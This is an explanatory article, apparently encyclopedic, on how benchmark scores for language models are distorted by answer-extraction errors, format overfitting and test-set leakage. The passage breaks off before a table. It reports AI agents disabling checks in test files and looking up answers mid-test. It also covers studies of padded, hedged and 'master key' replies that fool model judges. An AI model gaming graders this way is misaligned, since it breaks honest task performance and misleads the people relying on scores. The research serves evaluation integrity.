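# Format overfitting and test-set leakage in the evaluation of large language models

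## How a model's reply becomes a score, and two ways the score misleads

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers and outside researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the replies. For example, MMLU is a multiple-choice test across academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. An item is a question or task together with its reference answer or hidden tests. A benchmark can have thousands of items, so software usually grades the replies, and the score is the share of items it marks correct.

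Scores can rise without a matching gain in ability. In format overfitting, a developer tunes a model to a benchmark's prompt or answer format, which raises its score more than its ability. In test-set leakage, often called "contamination" in papers, the model has had access to test items or their answers, either in training or during the test. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described both problems as forms of cheating in *xFinder*, a paper on software that extracts answers from models' replies.

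### Two items, from prompt to verdict

Most evaluation software converts each test item to a common form, wraps it in a prompt template (fixed wording and layout), extracts the answer from the model's reply, and checks it against a key. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of test items in training data, prints an example from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge and common sense. In the example, a person wants to save money for a vacation. Option B is to quit eating lunch out, and the other three options include having lunch with friends and making more phone calls. The template tells the model to respond with "the answer is (X)", where X is the correct letter, and five solved questions in the same layout come before this item.

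After the model replies that the answer is (B), an answer extractor picks out the letter. The extractor is often a regular expression, a fixed text pattern, which here would find the words "the answer is" and take the letter after them. The grader compares that letter with the key, and the item earns a point. A reply such as "eating at home would save the most" is just as correct, but it doesn't match the pattern, and graders commonly count such a reply as wrong. Extractors can also pick out the wrong letter. Yu and colleagues describe a case from OpenCompass, a popular evaluation framework, in which a model ruled out option A and then settled on D, but the extractor returned A. The key was C, so the reply was correctly marked wrong even though the extractor had returned a letter the model didn't choose.

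Free-answer mathematics leaves more room for such trouble. In the first test item of GSM8K, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The question is how much she makes per day, and the reference answer is 18. The template in EvalScope, an evaluation tool, includes instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer inside \boxed{}, a command that draws a box around a result in the typesetting language LaTeX. The GSM8K code in XTuner, a toolkit for training models, instead offers a "strict" method, which accepts only a number after four hash signs, and a "flexible" one, which takes the last number in the reply. A reply that ends "so she makes 9 × 2 = $18 every day" fails under the strict method but passes under the flexible one. If the model adds that this comes to $126 a week, the reply also fails under the flexible method, which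 extracts 126.

In nearly the same code from Oumi, another training toolkit, a programmer commented that the strict method "also tests the formatting of the model". Both toolkits use this code to calculate rewards during training, so training can teach a model to match the same pattern that decides whether its answer counts.

The final score also depends on how the results are averaged. MMLU has 57 subjects of unequal size, and averaging over subjects instead of questions moves the result by several percentage points. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop the widely used grading framework LM Evaluation Harness, point this out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*.

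### Scoring by probabilities instead

Some graders never read a reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so software can calculate how probable each answer option is as a continuation of the question. For a prompt x and an option y made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ, Biderman and colleagues write out the calculation, which in plain form is:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

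The grader does this for every option and takes the one with the highest total as the model's answer. Each extra token adds a log-probability of zero or less, so longer options tend to score lower. Many evaluators therefore divide the total by the option's length in tokens or bytes. A less common correction subtracts the option's log-probability without the question. The difference measures how much more likely the question makes that option.

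This method needs no extractor or random sampling, but it has its own format problems. The grader may score just the letter "B" or the full text "quit eating lunch out", and the results can differ. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) notes that when the grader scores the full text, two phrasings of the same answer can receive different scores, because a model assigns lower probability to rare words. When the grader scores only the first token, it skips any reasoning the model would have written before answering.

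Evaluators choose a scoring method largely according to the model. A base model, which has only been pre-trained on general text, often cannot stick to a question-and-answer format, so *Global PIQA* (2025), a common-sense benchmark in more than 100 languages, scores base models by probabilities and instruction-tuned models by the text they generate. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open-weight models by probabilities and closed models by generated text, because the companies that run the closed models do not share the probabilities. Any gap between open and closed models on that benchmark therefore partly reflects the different scoring methods.

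### What format overfitting is, and what it is not

If a model knows the answer but leaves out the expected phrase, it has failed to follow the format, and its score understates its ability. Instruction-following is the general skill of putting an answer wherever the prompt asks for it. It is a real ability, and a model that has it will cope when a new template asks for a box, a letter or a line of hash signs. Format overfitting, by contrast, produces a gain tied to one benchmark's conventions. It can be recognized because the gain shrinks when someone changes the template or the extractor but keeps the same questions.

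Evidence suggests that training produces such gains. In one kind of reinforcement learning, software checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites an observation by Xiaomi's model developers that the first steps of such training mainly taught their model to adapt to the answer extractor. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), a comparison run rewarded only the correct answer format, yet one model's score on one test rose from 20.6% to 28.2%. Answer formats can also conflict. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two popular mathematics training sets, NuminaMath, in which answers are boxed, and MetaMath, in which they follow the words "The answer is:". Training on both can give worse results than training on one.

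A simple formula shows how much is at stake. The parse rate is the share of replies in which the extractor finds an answer. Then:

measured accuracy = parse rate × accuracy on parsed replies

Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time. If the extractor can parse 98% of one model's replies, that model scores 0.98 × 0.80 = 78.4%. If it can parse only 85% of the other's, that one scores 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. Raising the second model's parse rate to 98% would add 10.4 points to its score without making any more of its answers correct. A model that already has a parse rate of 98% can gain at most two points this way.

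The formula holds if the grader counts every unreadable reply as wrong. Treating the accuracy on parsed replies as the model's true accuracy also assumes that the extractor reads those replies correctly, which it did not do in the OpenCompass case, and that unreadable replies are right as often as readable ones. The second assumption is doubtful because a model may run out of space on the hardest problems and never reach its final line. If only 40% of the unreadable replies in the second example were right, the model's true accuracy would be 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 74%, not 80%. The formula also leaves out any effect of the prompt on the answer itself, although small changes such as extra spaces or a different case for the option letters can alter a model's reply.

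This definition is awkward because teaching a model to use the expected phrase may bring its score closer to its true accuracy. The higher score misleads readers when they mistake the rise for new ability or compare the score with that of a model that didn't have the same tuning.

### What counts as leakage

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, define three levels of leakage by comparing the suspect part of the training data with the test set:

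- Exact: the suspect data consists of copies of test items.
- Semantic: for each test item, the suspect data includes a rewording with the same meaning.
- Domain: the suspect data comes from roughly the same distribution as the test, as when someone splits one benchmark at random, trains on one part and tests on the other.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) draws the lines differently. It puts copies and rewordings in one class, because keeping the items private would have prevented both, and puts familiar patterns in new items in another, because these change what the score measures. The domain level is indeed an odd case, because a developer who trains on GSM8K's official training set breaks no rule, yet has trained on the test's own distribution. Privacy also has limits, since a secret test written from published case reports may only measure recall of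 those reports, even if no item leaks.

Leaked test material can reach a model in pre-training, when a crawl of the web may pick up pages that reproduce a public benchmark. It can also enter in post-training, the later stage that uses example answers or rewards to turn a base model into an assistant or agent, because developers mix data from many sources, some of it machine-written. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open models, warns that such data can contain paraphrased or translated test items, which a search for identical text will miss. The report adds that leakage can lead developers to pick a worse version of a model, because they use the same benchmarks to choose between versions.

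The remaining route is look-up during the test, which has become possible because many models now work as agents with search and other tools. A model may find the answer in the test environment, e.g. in the version history of a software project that already contains the fix, or on the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three degrees of severity in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*: the search turns up pages about the benchmark, the question or its source passage, or the answer. They estimate that this inflates scores by up to 4%. Cleaning the training data does not prevent look-up. Whether it happens depends on the run, as Angulo and colleagues stress, so the same model on the same benchmark may be affected only when the network is on.

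Agents can also cheat without looking up the answer. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separates "solution contamination", where a model gets information that gives away the solution, from "grader gaming", where it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. Finding the corrected code online is solution contamination. Disabling the checks in a test file is grader gaming, and it isn't leakage because the agent has learned nothing about the answer.

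### What leakage adds to a score

Let f be the share of items that have leaked, p the model's accuracy on clean items and m its accuracy on leaked ones. Then:

score = (1 − f)p + fm

With f = 0.2, p = 0.6 and m = 0.95, the score is 0.48 + 0.19 = 67%, whereas a clean test would have given 60%. The inflation equals f(m − p), so leakage adds most to scores on the hardest benchmarks, where p is low.

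Chai and colleagues measured p and m. They fine-tuned a Mistral model on general instruction data that included some MMLU items, each appearing three times, and trained a comparison model without those items. On the leaked items, the comparison model scored 45.1% and the leaky one 89.2%. If a fifth of a test had leaked under those conditions, a model with a true score of 45.1% would score 53.9% according to the formula.

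The formula assumes that every item counts equally, that each is either leaked or clean, and that leaked items are no easier or harder than the others. It also assumes that seeing some items does not help with the rest, which the same experiments call into question. At the domain level, a model trained on one part of a benchmark and tested on another scored 47.5% on MMLU, against 40.6% for the comparison model. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, it scored 86.1% against 26.9%. For a benchmark like TruthfulQA, the formula could therefore badly understate the effect of leakage if p is set to the comparison model's accuracy, because training on the leaked items would also raise accuracy on the nominally clean ones.

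### Why comparisons suffer most

If leakage affected all models equally, rankings would mostly stay the same. When two models have the same f and m, their scores differ by (1 − f) times their true difference, so with a fifth of the items leaked, a real gap of ten points shrinks to eight but the order doesn't change. Unequal leakage can reverse the order. The model in the example above, with a true accuracy of 60% and a score of 67%, would outrank a model with no leakage and a true accuracy of 65%.

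Scores also mislead when a format suits one model better than another. Biderman and colleagues tested several base models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, most with four answer options, in two common prompt styles. When the grader scored the text of the answers, Llama-2-7B led Falcon-7B by 3.3 points (43.5% to 40.2%). When it scored the letters, the lead grew to 16.9 points because Falcon dropped to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. Falcon presumably knew as much science in both cases. Scores published by companies are even harder to compare, because companies seldom disclose the full prompts and settings they used.

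In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposed two terms for what developers may be doing. "Benchmaxxing" means optimising for a benchmark without training on its test items, e.g. by writing similar examples, tuning to the answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. "Benchleaking" means that the test items themselves enter training, so that the score reflects recall. The paper treats high scores that do not carry over to altered or freshly written versions of the test as a sign of benchmaxxing, and exact reproduction of test items absent from the prompt as a sign of benchleaking. By these definitions, format overfitting and training on other items from the same distribution are both forms of benchmaxxing, though Chai and colleagues count the latter as leakage. Look-up during the test fits neither term, because it adds nothing to the training data.

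## Re-grading the same replies with different answer extractors

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on the grader by saving a model's replies and grading them with several answer extractors. Because the replies stay the same, any difference between the scores comes from the grading. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B answered each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%. Accepting only a number after four hash signs gave 87.87%, and searching for answer phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

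These scores show that the extractors disagree, but someone has to read the replies to find out which extractor is right. Once a human reader has recorded each reply's final answer, researchers can calculate extraction accuracy, the share of replies from which the software extracts that same answer, and judgement accuracy, the share on which the software and the reader agree about whether the reply is correct. Judgement accuracy tends to be higher because the software can extract the wrong answer and still correctly mark the reply as wrong, as it did in the OpenCompass case described earlier.

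A grader's mistakes move the score only as far as they fail to cancel out:

score − true accuracy = (wrong replies marked right − right replies marked wrong) ÷ all replies

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports results for a set of short free-text answers, of which 115 were correct and 26 wrong, a true accuracy of 81.6%. Exact match, which requires an answer to be identical to the reference, rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, giving a score of 47.5%. A looser rule, which requires only that the reference appear somewhere in the answer, rejected 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones, giving 69.5%.

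### xFinder

Yu and colleagues made an early large comparison of this kind in 2024. In the same paper, they proposed replacing text patterns with xFinder, a small language model they trained to pick the final answer out of a reply.

They first built a dataset of replies labelled with the intended answer. Ten models answered questions from eight benchmarks, under prompts that varied in whether they included solved examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model how to phrase its last sentence. This produced 26,900 replies for training and 4,961 for testing. A further 4,482 replies, from eight models on eleven other benchmarks, formed a "generalization set". GPT-4 labelled each training reply twice, and people settled the disagreements and relabelled all the replies to mathematics questions. Two people labelled every reply in the test and generalization sets. Replies with no usable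 answer were labelled "No valid answer".

The team then fine-tuned 19 open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the training replies. Each model received the question, the reply, the type of answer and the permitted answers, but not the answer key, and learned to output the marked answer. To make the data more varied, the team added or removed options in half of the letter-choice questions. They also substituted another phrase in a tenth of the replies that used a set phrase such as "The final answer is A".

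On the generalization set, the smallest xFinder model reached an extraction accuracy of 93.42%. OpenCompass, the best pattern-based framework, reached 74.38%, the LM Evaluation Harness 67.80% and UltraEval 39.78%. The OpenCompass figure covers only letter-choice and mathematics questions, because its patterns handle no other types. On those 1,920 replies, xFinder's accuracy works out at 94.0%, so the difference in coverage does not explain the gap. The gap is narrower for judgement accuracy, where the small xFinder model reached 97.48% and OpenCompass 88.70%.

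The patterns were more accurate on the ordinary test set, at 79.37% for OpenCompass and 81.13% for the harness. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the test-set prompts, which told the models how to end their replies. An extractor's accuracy therefore depends partly on the prompt.

The paper's most striking numbers come from a test in which Yu and colleagues copied only the patterns from each framework and used their own prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 80.3% on GSM8K with the harness's patterns, 77.0% with those of OpenCompass and 2.2% with those of UltraEval, while xFinder gave 80.2% or 80.3% depending on the version. The prompt had not asked for replies that fit UltraEval's patterns, and running UltraEval with its own prompt might have given a very different score. The effect also depends on the model. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 74.4% under the OpenCompass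 patterns and 0.4% under UltraEval's, but Baichuan2-7B-Chat scored between 5.5% and 6.8% under every method because it rarely solved a problem and so had few points to lose.

The choice of extractor also changed the models' rankings. On CommonsenseQA, a common-sense benchmark, InternLM2-1.8B-Chat came fifth of ten models under OpenCompass and first under UltraEval. Its score barely changed (71.5% and 71.4%), but it rose because the UltraEval patterns extracted answers incorrectly from the stronger models' replies. The larger InternLM2-7B-Chat, for example, dropped from 82.6% to 66.9%.

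Yu and colleagues tested their own tool, using their own definition of a final answer and their own annotators. Four of the eight models in the generalization set had also supplied training replies, and GSM8K was among the training benchmarks. The two published versions of xFinder also sometimes produce different scores. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the larger version scored InternLM2-1.8B-Chat at 59.4% and the smaller one at 45.6%.

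### Where patterns still fail

A year later, an outside team ran its own test in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025). The team collected replies from eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. Four annotators extracted the intended answer from 1,000 of these replies. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. The annotators reached 98.5 with one another, where 100 is perfect agreement.

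When the prompt required only "Answer: [label]" as the reply, a set of 18 patterns and both versions of xFinder did almost equally well, at 97.9 and 98.4. When the prompt set no format, the patterns fell to 90.7 and the larger xFinder to 95.8. Replies that reasoned before answering were the hardest, at 84.3 for the patterns and about 90 for xFinder, although the annotators still reached 97.0. Scoring by the probability of the first token did worst without a set format, at 74.7.

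The scores showed the same pattern. With the strict format, changing the extraction method changed no model's MMLU-Redux score by more than a point. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama-3.2-1B scored 38.8% with pattern matching and 44.9% with xFinder, but Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger model, gained only 0.6 points from the change. A strict format therefore makes grading reliable, though the prompt can also change how well a model answers.

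In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) report the widest recent survey, covering 36 open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks. They told each model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer, then graded the replies with patterns adapted from the LM Evaluation Harness. They treated the verdicts of a large model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, as true, and it agreed with human graders on 97.5% of 3,212 checks. They distinguish parsing failures, where the extractor finds no answer, from matching failures, where it finds the answer but the comparison with the key gives the wrong result. The table below shows some of their results, with scores in percentage points relative to the true verdicts. The last column gives the average change in rank among the 36 models.

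| Model and type of task | Total error in score | From parsing | From matching | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, open-ended mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, open-ended mathematics | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 | up 4.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Qwen-3 4B, multiple choice | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | up 3.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | up 4.7 |
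| Gemma-3 27B, questions about a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |

Parsing now rarely fails on multiple-choice questions and questions about a passage, at least for medium-sized and larger models. It fails more often on mathematics, where the extractor found no answer in about 20% of the replies from Qwen-3 32B and more than 60% of those from Llama-3 70B. These failures lowered Llama-3 70B's score by 29 points, so fewer than half of its unparsed replies were correct. Larger models generally make fewer formatting errors, but the Llama results in the table show that size doesn't reliably predict a model's parse rate.

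Most of the other losses occur when the extracted answer is compared with the reference answer. Gemma-3 27B lost almost 29 points on questions about passages even though it put its answers in the right place. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues explain that such answers follow the formatting rules but are often too wordy to match. Gemma's rank barely fell, because most other models lost about as much on these tasks. Losses on multiple-choice tasks were uneven across models, so the ranks changed a great deal.

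Some of this depends on how carefully the patterns are written. *ABCD* (2026) graded replies to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with four patterns in sequence. The first, which looks for "answer is", extracted an answer from more than 95% of most models' replies but only 70–80% of those from two DeepSeek models. The later patterns extracted answers from all but one of the remaining replies.

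Agents introduce new sources of extraction error because their output mixes program code, printed data and prose. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes a data analysis agent that had to round a probability to two decimal places and correctly reported 0.61. The extractor took the 2 from the rounding command in the agent's code and marked the result wrong. In another run, the same calculation passed because the output was laid out differently.

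### Two faulty graders in mathematics

Mathematical answers are hard to grade because the same value can be written in many ways. The simplest way to check a grader is to run it on the reference solutions, which should score 100%. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used the LM Evaluation Harness to grade the reference solutions for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The solutions scored about 70%.

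The fault arose because the harness removed the \boxed{} command from the reference answer before passing it to Math-Verify, a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal. Math-Verify relies on this command to locate the expressions. For an answer such as the fraction 9/7 in LaTeX code, it therefore found no expression, and any reply scored zero. The harness's developers corrected the code so that it passes on the full reference solution, and the reference solutions now score 100%. The bug affected versions before 0.4.8 of August 2025, so Schaeffer and colleagues warn that MATH results calculated this way with older versions may be too low.

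No model could have escaped this bug by formatting its replies differently. The bug also affected every model on the same items, and such a fault is easy to miss because a comparison between models can still look plausible. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) took an easy precaution by testing its grader on artificial replies. For each of 1,319 GSM8K items and 500 MATH items, it put the reference answer in a box, in six layouts that differed in details such as spacing or a final full stop. The grader read every one correctly. The paper also kept the raw text of all the real replies, so that anyone who distrusts the grader can apply another. However, the check covers only boxed answers, and a grader could pass it and still misread answers in plain prose.

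The second case changed a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face compared thousands of open models. Its mathematics part used 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. Each prompt included five solved examples, and models had to end their replies with the same line as the examples, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists errors at every stage of the old grader. The grader found no answer in a reply that ended with "So it's" followed by the fraction 1/9. It extracted only the 0 from the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different values.

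In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the grader with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. Models gained 61 correct answers on average, or 4.66 points. The average gain was 8.27 points in algebra, where answers are often sets or matrices, and a few models gained nearly 90 points in algebra or prealgebra. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in a box, which the old grader could not parse.

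The top 20 in mathematics changed completely, with Nvidia's AceMath models in the lead and models derived from Qwen just behind. In the overall ranking, which also counted other benchmarks, the top four did not change, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with human verdicts, because Hugging Face measured only how far the new grader's results differed from the old one's. It is also unclear from the announcement whether Hugging Face re-graded the models' old replies or had the models produce new ones. Still, the listed errors are clear enough to show that the old scores were too low for many models.

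### Using a model as the grader

xFinder and later alternatives replace the pattern with a language model. An extractor such as xFinder picks out the reply's answer without access to the answer key, and ordinary software then compares that answer with the key. An answer matcher takes the question, the key and the reply, and determines whether the reply agrees with the key.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built a matcher by training a text classifier with only 210 million parameters on about a million replies. It agreed with Nemotron on 97.7% of multiple-choice replies, while patterns agreed on 88.8%. On questions about a passage the figures were 89.2% and 73.0%, and on open-ended mathematics 93.9% and 87.3%. They too were testing their own tool, which had an advantage because Nemotron had also supplied its training labels. General-purpose models of 12 to 14 billion parameters did about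 as well without special training.

A model does not always grade better than a pattern. In the same study, JudgeLM, a family of models made for judging, agreed with the true verdicts on at most 44.3% of GSM8K replies, compared with 94.4% for patterns. Using the trained matcher only when the pattern found no answer also helped little, for example with a rise from 88.8% to 90.5% on multiple choice. This would make sense if most errors arise in matching, since the fallback is never applied to those replies.

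Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to grading with a model. In tests by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 cost $5.15 to judge 800 replies, and the small xFinder model cost about $0.02. The 210-million-parameter matcher needs about a fifth of a second per reply on an ordinary laptop processor. Open-ended tasks with no reference answer are harder to grade, but *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that even there, a model with a single scoring guide sometimes matched or beat non-expert human graders, and it cost less than a thousandth as much.

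An extractor's accuracy on ordinary replies is a poor guide to its accuracy on unusual ones. Molfese and colleagues noticed that xFinder often accepted replies that contradicted themselves. In one, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then gave "B. Africa" as its answer. Human annotators had marked such replies as having no valid answer. The team constructed 1,000 such replies, and the larger xFinder flagged 1.9% of them and the smaller one 0.6%. Conflicting answers appeared in 23 of the 1,000 natural replies, so this weakness would shift most scores only slightly.

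A more troubling weakness is that the larger version of xFinder evidently answers some questions itself. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder texts that listed all the options without choosing one. On MMLU-Redux, the larger version still returned a letter in 15% to 59% of cases, depending on the wording, and 68% to 75% of those letters were correct. A model that failed to answer could therefore have earned points for the extractor's knowledge. The smaller version returned a letter even more often under one wording (97%), but its choices were right about as often as guesses.

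### Attempts to fool model graders

A test-taker might try to exploit graders that read for meaning by giving vague or long-winded replies. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this. Two models answered questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, without seeing the options. They answered once normally and once under each of three instructions: to pad the reply, to offer several answers when unsure, or to state the correct answer early and contradict it later. The researchers supplied the correct answer for the last instruction, so a real test-taker could not use that trick. Four models then served as matchers, grading the replies.

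The tricks generally lowered the scores. When matchers graded GPQA replies as either right or wrong, offering several answers turned failures into passes on at most 9.4% of questions, and it usually turned more passes into failures. Partial credit was easier to exploit. Offering several answers raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the test-taking models, in seven of eight comparisons, although the effects were small. The main exception to the general result was the smallest matcher, Gemma-2-2B, which gave far higher scores than the others on GPQA and sometimes passed every reply in a set. Khatore and colleagues conclude that answer matching generally withstands low-effort manipulation, but they used the same instructions for every question. Someone who adjusted the wording after seeing the matcher's grades might do better.

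Much stronger judges have accepted replies that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identified meaningless texts, which it calls "master keys", that judges marked as correct even when given the reference answer. A single generic sentence can be enough. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude-4, as well as models trained to compare replies with a reference.

The two results are compatible because padded or hedged replies, unlike master keys, still give a matcher something to compare with the reference answer. Models seldom give an empty phrase instead of an answer in an ordinary benchmark run, so the effect on published scores is probably small. The danger is greater when the judge's verdict is used as a training reward, because a model may hit on such a phrase by chance, be rewarded and learn to repeat it. An extractor that never sees the reference answer offers some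 protection, provided it does not answer the questions itself. Model judges can also mark the same answer differently in different runs, which pattern-based extractors never do.

### Format-following as an ability

Some evaluators defend strict grading because they consider following a format an ability in itself. The staff of the Open LLM Leaderboard took this view before they adopted Math-Verify. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes asked why that model had done so badly in mathematics. The staff replied that it gave good answers but did not copy the format of the solved examples, and that they expected "quality models" to do so. They argued that users need models that can follow a layout from examples, e.g. to write data in a given form. They added that requiring the examples' format helps show which models have overfitted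 to particular formats.

If post-training has left a model unable to give its final answer outside a box, format overfitting will raise its score when the grader expects a box and lower it when the grader expects another format.

The argument has force when the prompt clearly asks for a format and the model ignores it. Even then, as Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reply, the failure should not count against a model's mathematics or knowledge. An evaluator can report the parse rate and the accuracy separately. The argument does not apply to the other errors. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 2.2% with the UltraEval patterns, but the prompt had never asked for the layout those patterns require. A grader that rejects 0.333333 for 1/3 does not test a useful ability either.

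### The room for format tuning

Format tuning could win the points that correct replies lose under a strict grader. By Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' figures, Llama-3 70B could gain up to 29 points in open-ended mathematics by reliably ending its replies with "Final answer:". On multiple choice, Qwen-3 32B could gain about 23 points by writing its answers in the form the grader accepts, while Gemma-3 27B could gain almost nothing. All three figures assume the tuning would not change the answers themselves.

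None of these studies shows that a developer tuned a model for this purpose. Gemma-3's tidy multiple-choice replies might come from training on the formats of popular benchmarks or, equally, from good general instruction-following, and the saved replies would look the same either way. Distinguishing the two explanations requires experiments that change the requested format or the training itself.

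## Asking the same questions in different formats and wordings

To test whether a model would answer differently under another prompt, researchers must run it again rather than re-grade its saved replies. They keep the same questions but change the prompt template, the labels on the answer options, the required answer format, or the wording of the questions. The correct answers stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the new prompt, from how the grader handles the new replies, or from chance.

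*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool that varies prompt details such as colons, spaces and capital letters. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. For LLaMA-2-13B, the gap between equivalent formats reached 76 points.

### When the grader cannot read the reply

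A template can change a score simply by changing the parse rate. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, collected 140,000 replies from four models, which answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times under each of five types of template. One type asked for the bare answer and another for a JSON object, a common data format with named fields. Two asked for labelled lines, with or without markers around them, and the last asked for some reasoning followed by a line with the answer. Mehta calculated two measures for each model and task:

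Format Sensitivity Index = highest accuracy under any template − lowest accuracy under any template

Parseability Sensitivity Index = highest parse rate under any template − lowest parse rate under any template

The table shows both, in percentage points, averaged over the seven tasks.

| Model | Format Sensitivity Index | Parseability Sensitivity Index |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
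| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Failures to follow the template explain most of the spread. The JSON template prohibited markdown, but 85.3% of Phi-4's replies to it began with a markdown code marker. The extractor found an answer in only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies to this template, and Phi-4 scored 0.7%. Across all 140 combinations of model, task and template, accuracy correlated at 0.825 with parse rate, the share of replies in which the extractor found an answer. After Mehta adjusted for differences between models, tasks and templates, each extra percentage point of parse rate was associated with about 0.82 points of accuracy. The grading rule produces much of this link because it counts every unreadable reply as wrong.

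Mehta also capped replies at 24 tokens, or about one sentence. A model that reasoned first, as requested, could easily hit the cap before it reached the answer, so the spread may be smaller in a run with an ordinary limit.

An evaluator can estimate how much of a gap between templates comes from parsing failures by dividing each score by its parse rate. Suppose a model scores 71%, 68% and 52% under three templates, with parse rates of 99%, 97% and 74%. Its accuracy on parsed replies is 71.7%, 70.1% and 70.3%. The gap between the best and worst template shrinks from 19 points to 1.6, so parsing failures caused almost all of it.

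Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, proposed this correction and worked out when there are enough readable replies to trust it:

parse rate ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + n(ε ÷ vs)²)

Here n is the number of questions, ε the largest error the evaluator will accept, s the standard deviation of the marks on readable replies, and v a constant of about 2 for 95% confidence. For an accuracy near 70% and a tolerance of five points, a test of 200 questions needs a parse rate of at least 62%, so the estimate for the third template passes. It would fail on a test of 100 questions, which needs 77%. The condition covers only chance error, not the bias that arises when most of the unreadable replies are to hard questions.

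Some differences remain after the correction. In the same study, Mistral-7B's corrected accuracy averaged 58.7% when it had to answer with an option's letter and 4.2% when it had to answer with the option's text. However, three in ten of the study's multiple-choice estimates failed the reliability condition.

Replacing the grader is another way to separate its errors from the model's. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and graded the results both by conventional methods and with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, where the conventional method scored each option by its probability, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. Switching to the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates, which is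 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On GPQA Diamond it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On MATH, where the conventional grader could already recognise equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 under both methods.

The position at which software reads the probabilities can also affect comparisons between models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, tested six models on questions about graphs (networks of connected points) under five wordings of the instructions. When the software read the option letter directly after the prompt, one model's lead over another typically varied by 25 points across the wordings. The variation fell to five points when the software first added a line reading "ANSWER:". The extra line had almost no effect on questions about molecules and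 music.

Human readers checked some of the replies in Hua and colleagues' study. For 73% of the questions, all 12 templates led to the same verdict. For the other 27%, the template changed whether the model was right, but overall scores hardly moved because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

### When the format changes the answer

A strict output structure can lower accuracy even when the grader finds an answer in every reply. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave four models 100 of the hardest MATH problems. The models either reasoned freely or filled in a long JSON form with fields for the known values, the approach, the checked steps and the final answer. A third prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the structure from that of longer instructions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

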